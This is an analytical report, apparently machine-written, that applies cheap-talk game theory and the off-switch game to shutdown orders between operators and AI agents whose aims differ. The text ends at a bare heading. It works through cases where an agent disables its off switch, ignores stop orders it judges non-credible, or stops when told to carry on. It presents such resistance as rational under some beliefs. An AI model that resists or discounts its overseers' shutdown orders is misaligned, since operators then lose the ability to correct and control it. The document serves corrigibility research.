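# Shutdown commands as strategic signals between misaligned parties

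## A shutdown order as a message

A shutdown order is an instruction to stop work already under way. When the recipient can ignore it, the order is also a message. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other parties decide, can describe how much that message conveys. This is fairly simple when sender and recipient want the same thing, but harder when they do not, because a recipient who knows that the sender has different aims has a reason to doubt the order.

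Suppose an AI agent is moving a company's customer records from an old database to a new one overnight. At two in the morning, the operator on duty types an instruction to stop but gives no reason. The agent can stop, or it can carry on and finish by dawn. The operator may have seen damaged records arriving in the new database. Another team may want the server back, or the operator may be new and nervous. The agent cannot see the operator's screen, so it has to infer the reason from the order itself and from what it already knew about similar situations.

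The *principal* is the operator, who issues the shutdown order, and the *agent* is the AI system, which receives it and chooses whether to stop.

### Requested shutdown and enforced halt

The operator's instruction is a *requested shutdown*, which takes effect only if the agent complies. An *enforced halt*, such as cutting the power to the server, takes effect whatever the agent chooses, so it doesn't matter whether the agent believes the operator.

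OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company runs on its own research machines. The system connects to every research job in which a model produces output, and enforces a decision to stop or pause a job by halting its output within 35 seconds. If the central system goes down, model output stops too. OpenAI presented the system alongside other safeguards, such as sandboxes and monitoring, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the stop acts in the infrastructure that serves the model's output, so it works whether or not the researcher who wrote a job included a way to stop it. The 35-second delay comes from a cache in the step that checks each job's permission to run, and the company is trying to eliminate it.

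The model does not evaluate the order at any point in that sequence. Its estimate of the operators' motives does not affect whether the output stops, so the order's credibility does not matter.

Requests remain in use for practical reasons. An enforced halt might interrupt the migration in the middle of a record, while an agent that stops on request can finish the record and note where it left off. An enforced halt also reaches only the machines that whoever imposes it controls. And some enforced halts are partly requests, because a switch that the agent could disable beforehand works only if the agent leaves it alone.

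### What the agent can learn from the order

Game theorists call the operator's situation a signalling game. Chance determines the facts. The *sender* observes them and chooses a message, the *receiver* sees only the message and chooses an action, and the result affects both. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) make a human the sender and a robot the receiver. Here the principal is the sender and the agent is the receiver. The principal's *private information*, which it knows but the agent cannot observe, is the state of the records.

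In this example, all values are in hours of work, and the records can be in one of three states.

| State of the records | Probability | Repair work if the agent carries on | Principal wants | Agent wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 0 hours | Carry on | Carry on |
| Slightly damaged | 15% | 6 hours | Stop | Carry on |
| Badly damaged | 5% | 40 hours | Stop | Stop |

The last two columns follow from how much each party values finishing tonight. Suppose the principal values it at 4 hours of work, while the agent, whose objective rewards completed jobs, values it at 10. These figures are their *stopping thresholds*: each prefers to stop when the expected harm exceeds its threshold. The *bias*, which is the gap between what the two would want done if both knew the facts, is 6 hours here and causes disagreement only when the damage is slight.

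Before any order comes, the agent expects 0.15 × 6 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.9 hours of harm from carrying on. This is below its threshold of 10 hours, so it keeps working. When an order arrives, the agent revises its probabilities by *Bayesian updating*, which reweights each possible state by how likely the evidence was in that state. If the principal orders a stop exactly when it wants one, orders come on 20% of nights. An order then raises the probability that the records are badly damaged from 5% to 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 25%, and the remaining 75% is the probability of slight damage. Expected harm rises to 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 40 = 14.5 hours, so the agent stops.

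The same agent would carry on if the same order came from an operator who also orders a stop on half of the sound nights, to free the server for colleagues. With this operator, orders come on 60% of nights, the chance of bad damage given an order is only about 8%, and expected harm is 4.8 hours. The meaning of an order therefore depends on when the principal would have sent it and when it would have stayed silent, and the agent has to form a view of both.

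An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, with beliefs that fit them, in which neither party gains by changing only its own strategy. The version for games with private information is the perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Benavoli and colleagues set out its three requirements for the off-switch case. The receiver must hold some belief after every possible message. Each party's choice must be its best one, given that belief and the other's strategy. And after any message the sender does send, the receiver's belief must follow from Bayes' rule.

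The first operator and the agent satisfy all three. The operator orders a stop on damaged nights and stays silent on sound ones, because this always gets it the action it wants. The agent obeys because 14.5 exceeds 10. This is an *informative equilibrium*, meaning that the agent acts differently after different messages because it learns something from them. The equilibrium exists even though the two disagree about slight damage. The agent would rather keep working on slightly damaged nights, but it cannot tell them from badly damaged ones and finds it worthwhile to obey on both.

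Most formal work on shutdown leaves out bias. The robot of Benavoli and colleagues receives the same payoff as the human. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) is closer to the scene above because the human's message includes the command to shut down, but the robot still aims only to fulfil the human's preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which studies how private information affects an AI system's incentive to allow shutdown, also assumes common payoffs. The standard model for parties with different aims comes from economics. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a better-informed sender and a receiver whose action determines the welfare of both. They proved their results for communication in general, and this report applies them to an operator and an agent.

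### Why an order can always come to mean nothing

*Cheap talk* is a message that takes almost no effort to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified. The operator's order fits this definition because it takes a few keystrokes, the operator can withdraw it a minute later, and the agent cannot check the reasons behind it. If *h* is the harm, *a* the agent's action and *m* the message, the operator's payoff is U(*h*, *a*). Since *m* does not appear in this function, the message affects the payoff only through the agent's action.

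Every game of this kind has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which messages carry no information and the agent ignores them. In the migration, the principal could toss a coin each night and order a stop on heads. Orders would then arrive equally often whether the records are sound or ruined, so under Bayes' rule the agent's probabilities would not change. Expected harm is 2.9 hours with or without an order, and the agent carries on in both cases. Because the agent carries on whatever the message, and sending an order does not itself affect the principal's payoff, the principal does as well by tossing a coin as by any other policy. Neither party can therefore gain by changing its behaviour alone.

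This holds for any numbers. In any cheap-talk game, the sender can choose messages without regard to the facts, and the receiver can ignore them and take the action that looked best beforehand. Each strategy is a best response to the other. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state the general result and add that some games have no other kind of equilibrium, for instance when the sender wants the same action whatever the facts are.

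Under babbling, the agent does the same thing with or without an order, so it can still look obedient. If the agent had expected 12 hours of harm from the start, it would have stopped before the operator sent any order, and also on nights when no order came. An observer who saw only the nights with orders might think the agent was obeying them.

Both parties do worse under babbling. In the informative equilibrium the principal gains 3.2 hours on an average night, since the agent finishes on the 80% of nights when finishing is worth 4 hours and stops on the others. Under babbling the principal's average is 4 − 2.9 = 1.1 hours, and the agent's falls from 8 hours to 7.1. Neither party can fix this alone. If the principal starts ordering stops only on damaged nights, the agent still treats the orders as noise. If the agent starts obeying orders that are decided by a coin toss, it abandons a job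 worth an average of 7.1 hours to it every time the coin lands heads.

Babbling is always possible, but not necessarily likely. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argued that economists were wrong to assume either that ordinary talk generally leads to efficient results or that it is never credible. More recent theory gives some reason to expect talk to be informative. In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) studied players who use monotonic strategies. For a shutdown order, this would mean that the principal never sends a less alarming message when the harm is greater. Under a further regularity condition, only one equilibrium survives when the players repeatedly discard strategies that do worse than some alternative, and players who keep adjusting to each other's behaviour reach the same equilibrium. The paper presents these results as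 arguments for selecting informative equilibria. An operator and an agent with a long record of meaningless orders may not satisfy the conditions, and the theorem does not help parties whose interests leave babbling as the only equilibrium.

### The loss from stopping is not a cost of sending

A *costly signal* is a message that the sender must give something up to send. A shutdown order seems at first to qualify, because stopping the migration throws away a night's work, and a company would surely not do that without good reason.

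But the loss comes from the agent's response, as we can see by holding the agent's action fixed and varying only the message. If the agent carries on despite an order to stop, the job finishes and is still worth the same 4 hours to the principal. If the agent stops without an order, the principal loses those 4 hours anyway. The loss enters U(*h*, *a*) through the action *a*, so the order remains cheap talk however much output is lost when the agent obeys.

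In the informative equilibrium, the prospect of lost output helps keep the principal honest. On a night when the plant is sound, a needless shutdown order would lose the principal 4 hours of output, so it stays silent. This deterrent works only while the agent obeys. If the agent ignores orders, the principal loses nothing by sending a needless one. A babbling equilibrium can therefore exist even in a plant where an hour's stoppage costs millions.

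A rule that the operator must write an incident report before sending the order would create a real sending cost. The principal spends this time even if the agent ignores the order, so its payoff becomes U(*h*, *a*) − *c*. Suppose the report takes 3 hours. If the damage is slight, stopping saves the principal 6 hours of repair but forfeits 4 hours of value, and the net gain of 2 hours no longer justifies the report. If the damage is bad, the net gain is 36 hours, which is enough to justify it. The principal therefore sends the order only when the records are badly damaged, so an agent that understands the rule can put the expected harm at 40 hours and stop.

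This clarity lowers the principal's average from 3.2 hours a night to 2.75, because the principal now lets slight damage pass and has to write the report when the damage is bad. The agent already believed the order enough to obey it when no report was required, so in this example the principal didn't need the added clarity. Making an order burdensome to send is more useful where the agent would otherwise disregard it.

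Economists also study spending whose only purpose is to send a signal, which they call burning money. In *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik (2005) built on earlier work showing that the option to burn money can add equilibria to Sobel and Crawford's model. He proved that as the maximum amount a sender can burn shrinks towards zero, the set of equilibria approaches the set that exists when the sender cannot burn money at all. This suggests that a token fee on shutdown orders would change little.

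The two sorts of cost are easy to confuse, even in a formal model. Benavoli and colleagues consider a version of their game in which communication has a cost proportional to the length of the human's message. The robot bears this cost whether it acts at once, does nothing or *defers*, meaning that it waits for the human's decision. The cost therefore doesn't affect the robot's choice. A small extra cost on the robot's response does affect it, because it applies only if the robot defers and the human must communicate again. With that extra cost, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences never defers.

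Another remedy is *commitment*, which means binding oneself in advance to a rule for when to send an order or how to respond to one. Before the migration starts, the principal might install a checker that sends the stop order whenever more than one record in a hundred fails a test, and give up the power to send or suppress the order by hand. The agent could also bind itself to stop on any order. A binding rule can make an agent act on orders that it would otherwise ignore. If the principal announces such a rule but stays free to break it, the announcement is still cheap talk.

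### Who the parties can be

The definitions require only that one party knows something, another party acts, and both have preferences about the result. For a software agent, a "belief" is a probability that guides its choice, and a "preference" is whatever its objective or training leads it to pursue. The theory requires no further assumptions about the agent's inner life.

In the migration, the two parties are a person and an AI system, and the bias arises because the system's objective puts more weight on finishing jobs than the operator does. Two AI agents that serve different users can be in the same position. A seller's agent might tell a buyer's purchasing agent to stop placing orders because the stock list is wrong. That may well be true, but the seller may also have noticed that the listed price is too low, and the buyer's agent knows that the seller's agent works for the seller.

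Organisations also send each other shutdown orders. A software supplier that tells a hospital to stop using a scheduling program knows more about the defect than the hospital does. But the supplier is concerned about its liability, while the hospital has appointments to keep the next day. The supplier may be unable to switch off the program on the hospital's computers, so it can only ask, and the hospital has to judge how serious the defect must be for this supplier to have asked.

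## The off-switch game: the order when both sides want the same thing

In the best-known formal model of a shutdown order, the two sides have no conflict of interest. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) when an AI agent that could disable its off switch would leave the switch working. Their agent, a robot, has no goals of its own. It tries to maximise value for its principal, a human, but is unsure what the principal values. An order to stop is useful to the agent because it carries information about what the principal values.

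### Act, switch off or defer

The agent has an action ready, such as carrying on with the database migration. The action is worth *u* to the principal, and switching off is worth 0. The principal knows *u*, while the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, which yields *u*. Disabling the off switch counts as acting, because the principal can no longer intervene.
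- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, by telling the principal what it plans to do and waiting. The principal then either lets the action go ahead, which yields *u*, or switches the agent off, which yields 0.

Both parties receive the same payoff in every case. An agent that defers gives up the ability to ignore the answer, so a stop order then takes effect.

A principal who makes no mistakes allows the action when *u* is positive and stops it when *u* is negative. Deferring therefore yields the greater of *u* and 0, and the agent can expect E[max(*u*, 0)], where E is the average over the agent's beliefs. An agent that doesn't defer has to make one choice for all possible values of *u*, so it can expect only the greater of E[*u*] and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring is never worse, and that it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks *u* could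 be either positive or negative. They compare this with a theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

If finishing the migration were worth 4 hours to the agent, as it is to the operator, both would average 3.2 hours a night if the agent deferred and 1.1 if it always carried on.

The same comparison works for a continuous range of values. Suppose the agent's belief about *u* is a normal distribution with mean μ = 0.5 and standard deviation σ = 1. Acting is worth 0.50. The value of deferring is

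E[max(*u*, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. With these numbers it comes to 0.5 × 0.691 + 0.352, or about 0.70. The gain of 0.20 comes entirely from the 31% of cases in which *u* is negative and the principal stops the action. The agent thinks the action is probably good, but it still does better by asking.

The agent has a reason to defer only if the principal's choice depends on *u*. If the principal decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 0.25, half the 0.50 expected from acting at once, so the agent would act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken such a random shutdown to a lightning strike, which gives the agent no information about its objective.

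### How much human error the agent tolerates

Real operators make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the agent's best move for any belief about *u* when the principal sometimes picks the worse option. If this happens with a fixed probability *e*, deferring is worth

(1 − *e*) E[max(*u*, 0)] + *e* E[min(*u*, 0)].

In the normal example this equals 0.698 − 0.896*e*, which falls below the 0.50 from acting once *e* exceeds about 0.22. This limit on *e* depends heavily on how sure the agent is, so the table keeps the mean at 0.5 and varies the standard deviation.

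| Standard deviation of the agent's belief | Value of acting | Value of deferring to an error-free principal | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.502 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.542 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.698 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.073 | 35% |

A confident agent expects to gain little by asking, so even a small chance of a wrong answer outweighs the gain. This can be reasonable, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

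A principal who stops good actions also discourages deference more than one who misses bad ones. Wängberg and colleagues allow different error rates for good and bad actions. In the normal example, if the principal stops every bad action, the agent will still defer when up to 28% of good actions are stopped too. If the principal never stops a good action, the agent does better by deferring even when the principal misses most of the bad ones.

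Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model of error, in which the principal errs mostly when little is at stake. The probability that the principal allows the action is 1/(1 + exp(−*u*/β)), and a larger β means more erratic decisions. At β = 1, the principal errs 48% of the time when *u* is 0.1 but 12% of the time when *u* is 2. For the agent in the normal example, the overall error rate is then 31%, and deferring is worth exactly as much as acting. The agent tolerates a higher error rate here than the 22% in the table because most of the errors do little harm.

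A designer could make deference more robust by making the agent less certain, which strengthens its incentive to defer. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. Extra uncertainty lowers that value, and the loss grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from.

### Preferences as messages

The off-switch game does not specify where the agent's belief about *u* comes from. Benavoli and colleagues fill this gap by letting the principal send a message before the agent moves. The message is a set of choices between pairs of options. In their example, the options are risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and the principal might choose 6.5 units over 3.5. The agent uses these choices to infer a probability distribution over the principal's possible utility functions. It then compares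 a new recipe with the principal's usual one, and can make the new recipe, do nothing or defer. The difference in value between the two recipes corresponds to *u*.

The principal's choices contain random errors, both in the message and in any later decision to switch the agent off. Each time the principal compares two options, an independent error with standard deviation *s* distorts the value of each. The principal then prefers option *z* to option *y* with probability

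Φ((ν(*z*) − ν(*y*)) / (√2 *s*)),

where ν is the true value. The original paper divides by *s* alone. The follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, corrects this to √2 *s*, because each comparison involves two errors. If *s* is 1, the principal picks the better option 76% of the time when the values differ by 1, and 98% of the time when they differ by 3. Noise of this size would cut the value of deferring in the normal example from 0.70 to 0.53, which still beats acting.

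Benavoli and colleagues reach the same conclusions as the original game. An uncertain agent always does best to defer to a principal who makes no errors. An agent that is certain of the principal's values never does best by deferring to a principal who errs. When the agent is uncertain and the principal errs, whether the agent should defer depends on how uncertain it is and how error-prone the principal is.

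Benavoli and colleagues also prove that the principal does best by being honest. The message affects the principal only through the agent's choice, and the agent chooses whatever it believes is best for the principal, so a false message can only make that choice worse. But when the errors are random, a principal who is about to reject the better option may do best to mislead the agent if there is only a single round. They expect honesty to be best over repeated rounds, but they leave the proof to later work and assume honesty in the rest of their analysis.

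An agent that is certain will not defer if deferring carries an extra penalty. An uncertain agent will also not defer if the penalty exceeds what it expects to gain by asking. In the normal example with an error-free principal, that gain is 0.20. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a principal who wants to keep a working off switch should not penalise communication with the agent.

They tested the theory in 1,000 simulations. Each one drew a random utility function, generated 30 error-prone choices from it and passed them to four agents that each estimated the function differently. One agent kept only the most probable function and never deferred. This was inevitable, because it treated its estimate as certain and the principal made errors. The other three agents tracked their uncertainty and made similar decisions, although two of them used rough approximations to save computing time.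 An agent may therefore not need exact probabilities to defer sensibly.

Some apparent errors may come from how people are asked for their preferences. The follow-up paper considers a principal who cares about two things, such as speed and safety, and has no fixed way of trading them off. If forced to choose between a faster option and a safer one, the principal may answer differently from one day to the next. The agent will read these reversals as mistakes, even though the principal is perfectly rational, and an agent that is certain of its estimate will then refuse to defer. The paper proposes letting the principal answer that the options are not comparable. It notes that the preference data used to train current AI systems generally doesn't allow this answer.

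### When the agent's model is wrong

These results assume that the agent's beliefs, though uncertain, are correctly set up. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when they are not. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's game, a risky action is worth 2 points to the principal in half of cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe action is always worth 1. In 10% of games, the agent's reward function contains a sign error, which makes the risky action appear worth either 2 or 54.

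The faulty agent does not know which case it is in, and it correctly assumes that the principal's instructions depend on the case. But the risky action looks better to it in both cases, so no instruction can change its choice, and adding a shutdown command doesn't help. The agent takes the risky action and loses 50 points in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 points per game. It can't earn more than 2 points in any game, so the expected result is negative whatever the principal orders.

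This is consistent with the original theorem, under which the agent strictly gains by deferring only if it thinks *u* might be negative. The faulty agent is uncertain, but its uncertainty does not cover the fault.

As a safeguard, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017 that an agent test its own model by obeying for a trial period, and keep deferring if the model predicts the principal's orders badly. Carey replies that the test would miss some faults. An agent that cannot tell a good action from a bad one might predict every order correctly and still carry out the wrong action each time.

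The Alignment Forum discussion *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives a more general answer, that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, though some methods are more fragile than others. That is true, but Carey is concerned with how much has to be right for a method to work. Deference in the off-switch game depends on the agent's whole reward function and all its prior beliefs. A hard-coded stop depends on a much smaller piece of code. In the same game, it would let the principal earn 0.9 points on average despite the sign error, provided the agent could not avoid the situations in which the stop works.

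### Listening without obeying

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an agent with a sound model may also refuse to defer. In his example, Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, while deferring is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. This advantage disappears once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. An answer might mislead Rob because he mishears Alice, or because she is lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically.

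Neth also separates deferring, where Rob has to accept Alice's answer, from learning, where he hears her answer but can still do as he likes. Suppose 2% of answers are misleading. When Alice says no, the probability that she would benefit from the booking falls from 90% to about 16%. But a booking she wants is worth 45 to her on average, while one she doesn't want is worth −5, so booking still has an expected value of about 2.8. Rob therefore books whatever Alice says, even though her answer changes his beliefs a great deal.

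The off-switch game treats the order as binding once the agent has deferred. In requested shutdown, however, the agent can hear the order before deciding whether to comply. This makes no difference if the principal never makes mistakes, because the agent would want to follow the order anyway. But an agent whose principal does make mistakes might sincerely ask for instructions and then ignore them.

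One reply is that an agent with good reason to distrust an answer should not follow it. Neth accepts that Rob is acting rationally, and that his behavior may look acceptable if his initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. If deference depends on the agent's initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard.

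Neth's other objection is that some agents may not want information. The theorem on free information assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to learn something that could mislead it. Exact updating also takes too much computation in many realistic problems, so a sensible agent should allow that it may update wrongly. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also avoid information. The follow-up paper to Benavoli and colleagues discusses the case for such ranges and responds that learning with exact probabilities is a separate issue from representing imprecise preferences.

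These arguments show that deference is not guaranteed, but not how often it would fail. Neth answers that misleading signals are common and that a single failure could be irreversible. The objection's strength therefore depends on the stakes. An unwanted hotel booking is a nuisance, but Neth also imagines an agent that carries out a climate plan without asking and permanently turns the sky orange.

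### The missing bias

Every agent so far has tried to do what is best for the principal, though Carey's faulty one was mistaken about what that was. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this assumption explicit when they compare their game with economic models of a company and its employees. Employees have interests of their own, whereas the human and robot in the off-switch game have no inherent misalignment. Problems arise only because nobody can write down a reward function that is right in every situation. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an agent that shares the human's aims but has private information sometimes avoids shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational.

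Wängberg and colleagues come closest to modelling a conflict of interest. They represent a mistaken principal as a rational one who wants the opposite of what is good for them. This is a mathematical device for describing errors, and Benavoli and colleagues criticise it as artificial. The agent still tries to serve the principal's real interests.

When the agent is biased, a correct order can look like a mistake to it. If the damage in the migration is slight, the operator is right to order a stop, but the biased agent loses 4 hours by obeying. Better judgement by the operator would not remove this loss. The argument for honesty also fails, because it relied on the agent using the truth for the operator's benefit. An operator who knows that the agent would carry on through slight damage has a reason to call the damage serious, and an agent that knows this has a reason to doubt the operator.

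## A yes-or-no stop order between parties who disagree about when to stop

A model with two numbers can show how large the bias can be before a stop order fails. Let *h* be the harm that follows if the agent carries on, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst possible. Only the principal knows *h*, and the agent initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Finishing the job is worth *p* to the principal and *a* to the agent. Stopping avoids the harm but gives up the finished job, so compared with carrying on, it is worth *h* − *p* to the principal and *h* − *a* to the agent. So *p* and *a* are the parties' stopping thresholds, the levels of harm above which each prefers to stop. As in the database migration, the agent cares more about finishing, so *a* is larger than *p*.

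The principal sends a cheap-talk message, either "stop" or "carry on", and the agent then decides what to do. Silence can serve as "carry on".

This model applies standard cheap-talk theory to shutdown and is not a published result about AI. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies Sobel and Crawford's theorem to AI agents with misaligned objectives, but its receiver picks a point on a scale, and the paper does not cover shutdown.

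### When the agent obeys

Suppose the agent does whatever the message asks. The principal then orders a stop whenever *h* exceeds *p*, because those are the cases in which it gains from one. The agent can work this out. All it can conclude from an order is that *h* lies somewhere between *p* and 1, where the average is (1 + *p*)/2. It gains by obeying only if

(1 + *p*)/2 ≥ *a*.

After "carry on", *h* lies between 0 and *p*. Every value in that range is below *a*, so the agent wants to continue, and the only open question is whether it would obey a stop order.

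With *p* = 0.2, the principal orders a stop in 80% of cases, and the average harm in those cases is 0.6. An agent with *a* = 0.5 gains 0.1 on average each time it obeys. An agent with *a* = 0.7 would lose 0.1 on average by obeying, so it ignores the order. This second agent does care about harm and would stop of its own accord in 30% of cases if it could see *h*, but it cannot tell those cases from the others in which it receives an order.

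The condition can also be written as *a* − *p* ≤ 1 − *a*. The left side is the length of the disputed range, where only the principal wants to stop, and the right side is the length of the agreed range, where both do. For the agent at 0.5, the disputed range is 0.3 long and the agreed range is 0.5 long. For the agent at 0.7, the disputed range is 0.5 long and the agreed range is 0.3 long.

While the agent obeys, the job stops exactly when the principal wants, which is worth an average of 0.32 per job to the principal compared with never stopping. This gain stays the same as the bias *a* grows from 0.3 to 0.6, then falls to zero just above 0.6. Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025), in *When Can Communication Be Informative?*, found the same pattern for any receiver with two actions and a finite number of possible states. If any informative equilibrium exists, there is one in which the sender gets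 its preferred action in every state.

The agent with a threshold of 0.5 is unusually easy to persuade because it expects harm of 0.5 before any message, which leaves it undecided. In Stanford lecture notes on cheap talk, Kevin Smith considers a case with the receiver's threshold at this midpoint and finds an informative equilibrium unless the sender's bias is so large that it wants the same action whatever the facts. The agent with a threshold of 0.7 initially believes the job should continue, so an order has to change its mind.

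### Why stronger words do not help

An operator whose orders have no effect might add the word "critical" or give a reason, such as that a tenth of the records are corrupt. The agent with a threshold of 0.7 would obey a message that the principal sent only when *h* was above 0.7. Both sides would benefit, since stopping only in those cases is worth 0.195 per job to the principal and 0.045 to the agent, while an ignored order is worth nothing to either.

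But the principal also wants a stop when *h* is 0.5, where it gains 0.3. If saying "critical" gets a stop, the principal will say it then too, and again when *h* is 0.3. Soon the principal says it whenever *h* is above 0.2, and the average harm in those cases is back to 0.6.

The same reasoning rules out every possible vocabulary. The agent may sometimes act at random, so let *q* be the probability that it stops after a given message. The principal's expected gain from sending that message is *q*(*h* − *p*). Now suppose (1 + *p*)/2 is less than *a*, but some messages still lead to a higher *q* than others.

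1. When *h* is above *p*, the principal's gain rises with *q*, so it sends a message with the highest *q* available. When *h* is below *p*, it sends one with the lowest.
2. The messages with the highest *q* therefore come from the whole range between *p* and 1. Taken together, the average harm behind them is (1 + *p*)/2, which is less than *a*.
3. At least one of these messages must then have an average harm below *a*. After that message the agent does best to carry on, so its *q* is zero.
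4. But this was the highest *q*, so no message ever makes the agent stop. That contradicts the assumption that some messages work better than others.

Every equilibrium is then a babbling one. Kamada and Siththaranjan rely on the same step, that every sender who wants an action picks the message most likely to produce it. They also show that every equilibrium of a two-action game has an equivalent that uses at most two messages. If the agent can only stop or carry on, fifty shutdown codes can therefore do no more than "stop" and "carry on". More than two messages might be useful if the agent could also slow down.

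The agent understands the principal's message but may not believe it. Farrell and Rabin distinguish talk that fails because the listener doesn't understand it from talk that fails because the listener doesn't believe it, and argue that people who share a language face only the second problem. Farrell's *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993) builds a theory on this assumption, treating the literal meaning of even an unexpected message as clear and only its credibility as uncertain. Farrell and Rabin call a statement *self-signalling* if the speaker would want it believed only if it were true, and a listener can use this condition to test credibility. In their example of a statement that fails the test, a job applicant wants the demanding, better-paid post whatever her ability, so her claim to be able is not credible. "The harm is above 0.7" fails in the same way, because a principal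 who sees harm of 0.3 would also like the agent to believe it.

A reason that the agent can check gives it grounds to believe the order. If the operator attaches a sample of corrupt records that the agent can compare with the originals, the message is no longer cheap talk, because an operator with sound records could not send it. A binding rule on when to send the order, or a loss to the principal from sending it, can also restore the agent's belief, because each changes the cases in which the principal sends the order.

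The proof assumes a single order from a principal who exaggerates whenever that serves its interests. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory implies. An operator who reserved "critical" for serious damage on principle could be credible to an agent that knew this. But the agent would then be trusting the operator's character, and would need evidence of it beyond the operator's own assurances.

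### When some levels of harm are likelier than others

Nothing in the proof depends on every level of harm being equally likely, apart from the value of the average. For any distribution, the agent follows both messages if

E[*h* | *h* > *p*] ≥ *a* and E[*h* | *h* < *p*] ≤ *a*,

where E[*h* | *h* > *p*] is the average harm in the cases where the principal wants to stop. When *a* is larger than *p*, the second condition always holds.

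*Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent test for a finite list of states. For each action, the test adds up the receiver's gains from that action across the states in which the sender prefers it, weighting each gain by the state's probability. If neither total is negative, the sender does best by always recommending the action it prefers, and the receiver obeys. If either total is negative, the sender can do no better than babbling.

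In the migration, the principal wanted to stop for both slight and bad damage, and the agent's threshold was 10 hours. The agent's total for stopping is

0.15 × (6 − 10) + 0.05 × (40 − 10) = −0.6 + 1.5 = 0.9 hours,

so it obeys. Suppose slight damage becomes more common and its probability rises to 40%, while that of bad damage stays at 5%. The total becomes −1.6 + 1.5 = −0.1, and the agent ignores the order. The database is now in worse shape on average, yet an order to stop has become less credible, because more of the orders concern damage that the agent would rather tolerate. The change happens when the probability of slight damage passes 37.5%.

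This test is quick because the agent has only two actions. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of states. Babichenko and colleagues prove that with many states and many actions, even approximating the sender's best equilibrium is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method for it.

Kamada and Siththaranjan prove that a two-action game can have an informative equilibrium only if both parties want to stop in some state and both want to carry on in another. If they agree in every state, an informative equilibrium always exists. If they agree in some states and disagree in others, whether one exists depends on how much each party gains or loses, as well as on which action each prefers. The agents at 0.5 and 0.7 are both in this last case, since each agrees with the principal about very high and very low harm but disagrees about some levels in between.

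### When the agent does not believe "carry on"

The bias can also run the other way. Suppose the migration agent's training penalised it heavily for every damaged record, while the operator is under pressure to finish by morning. Let *p* be 0.6 and *a* be 0.2, so the operator wants to stop only when *h* is above 0.6. When it orders a stop, the average harm is 0.8, well above *a*, so the agent has no reason to resist.

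"Carry on" is now the message in doubt. The principal sends it whenever *h* is below 0.6, where the average harm is 0.3. This exceeds the agent's threshold of 0.2, so the agent stops anyway. To be credible, "carry on" has to satisfy

*p*/2 ≤ *a*.

Changing the wording doesn't help here either, because every principal who sees harm below 0.6 would use whichever reassurance worked best, including "we have checked and it is fine".

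Together, the two conditions mean that the agent follows the principal's messages when *a* is between *p*/2 and (1 + *p*)/2. This range covers half the scale for any value of *p*.

| Principal's threshold *p* | Agent's threshold *a* | Average harm after "stop" | Average harm after "carry on" | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Follows both messages |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Always carries on |
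| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Follows both messages |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Always stops |

An agent that always stops can leave the principal worse off, even though this may seem the safer failure. With *p* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.2, the principal loses 0.1 per job on average compared with letting every job run to the end. If the agent believed "carry on", the principal would gain 0.08 instead. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats both kinds of failure as part of the shutdown problem. An agent should neither block nor cause a shutdown, and it should pursue its objectives effectively when nobody is shutting it down.

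### When the agent does not know the principal's threshold

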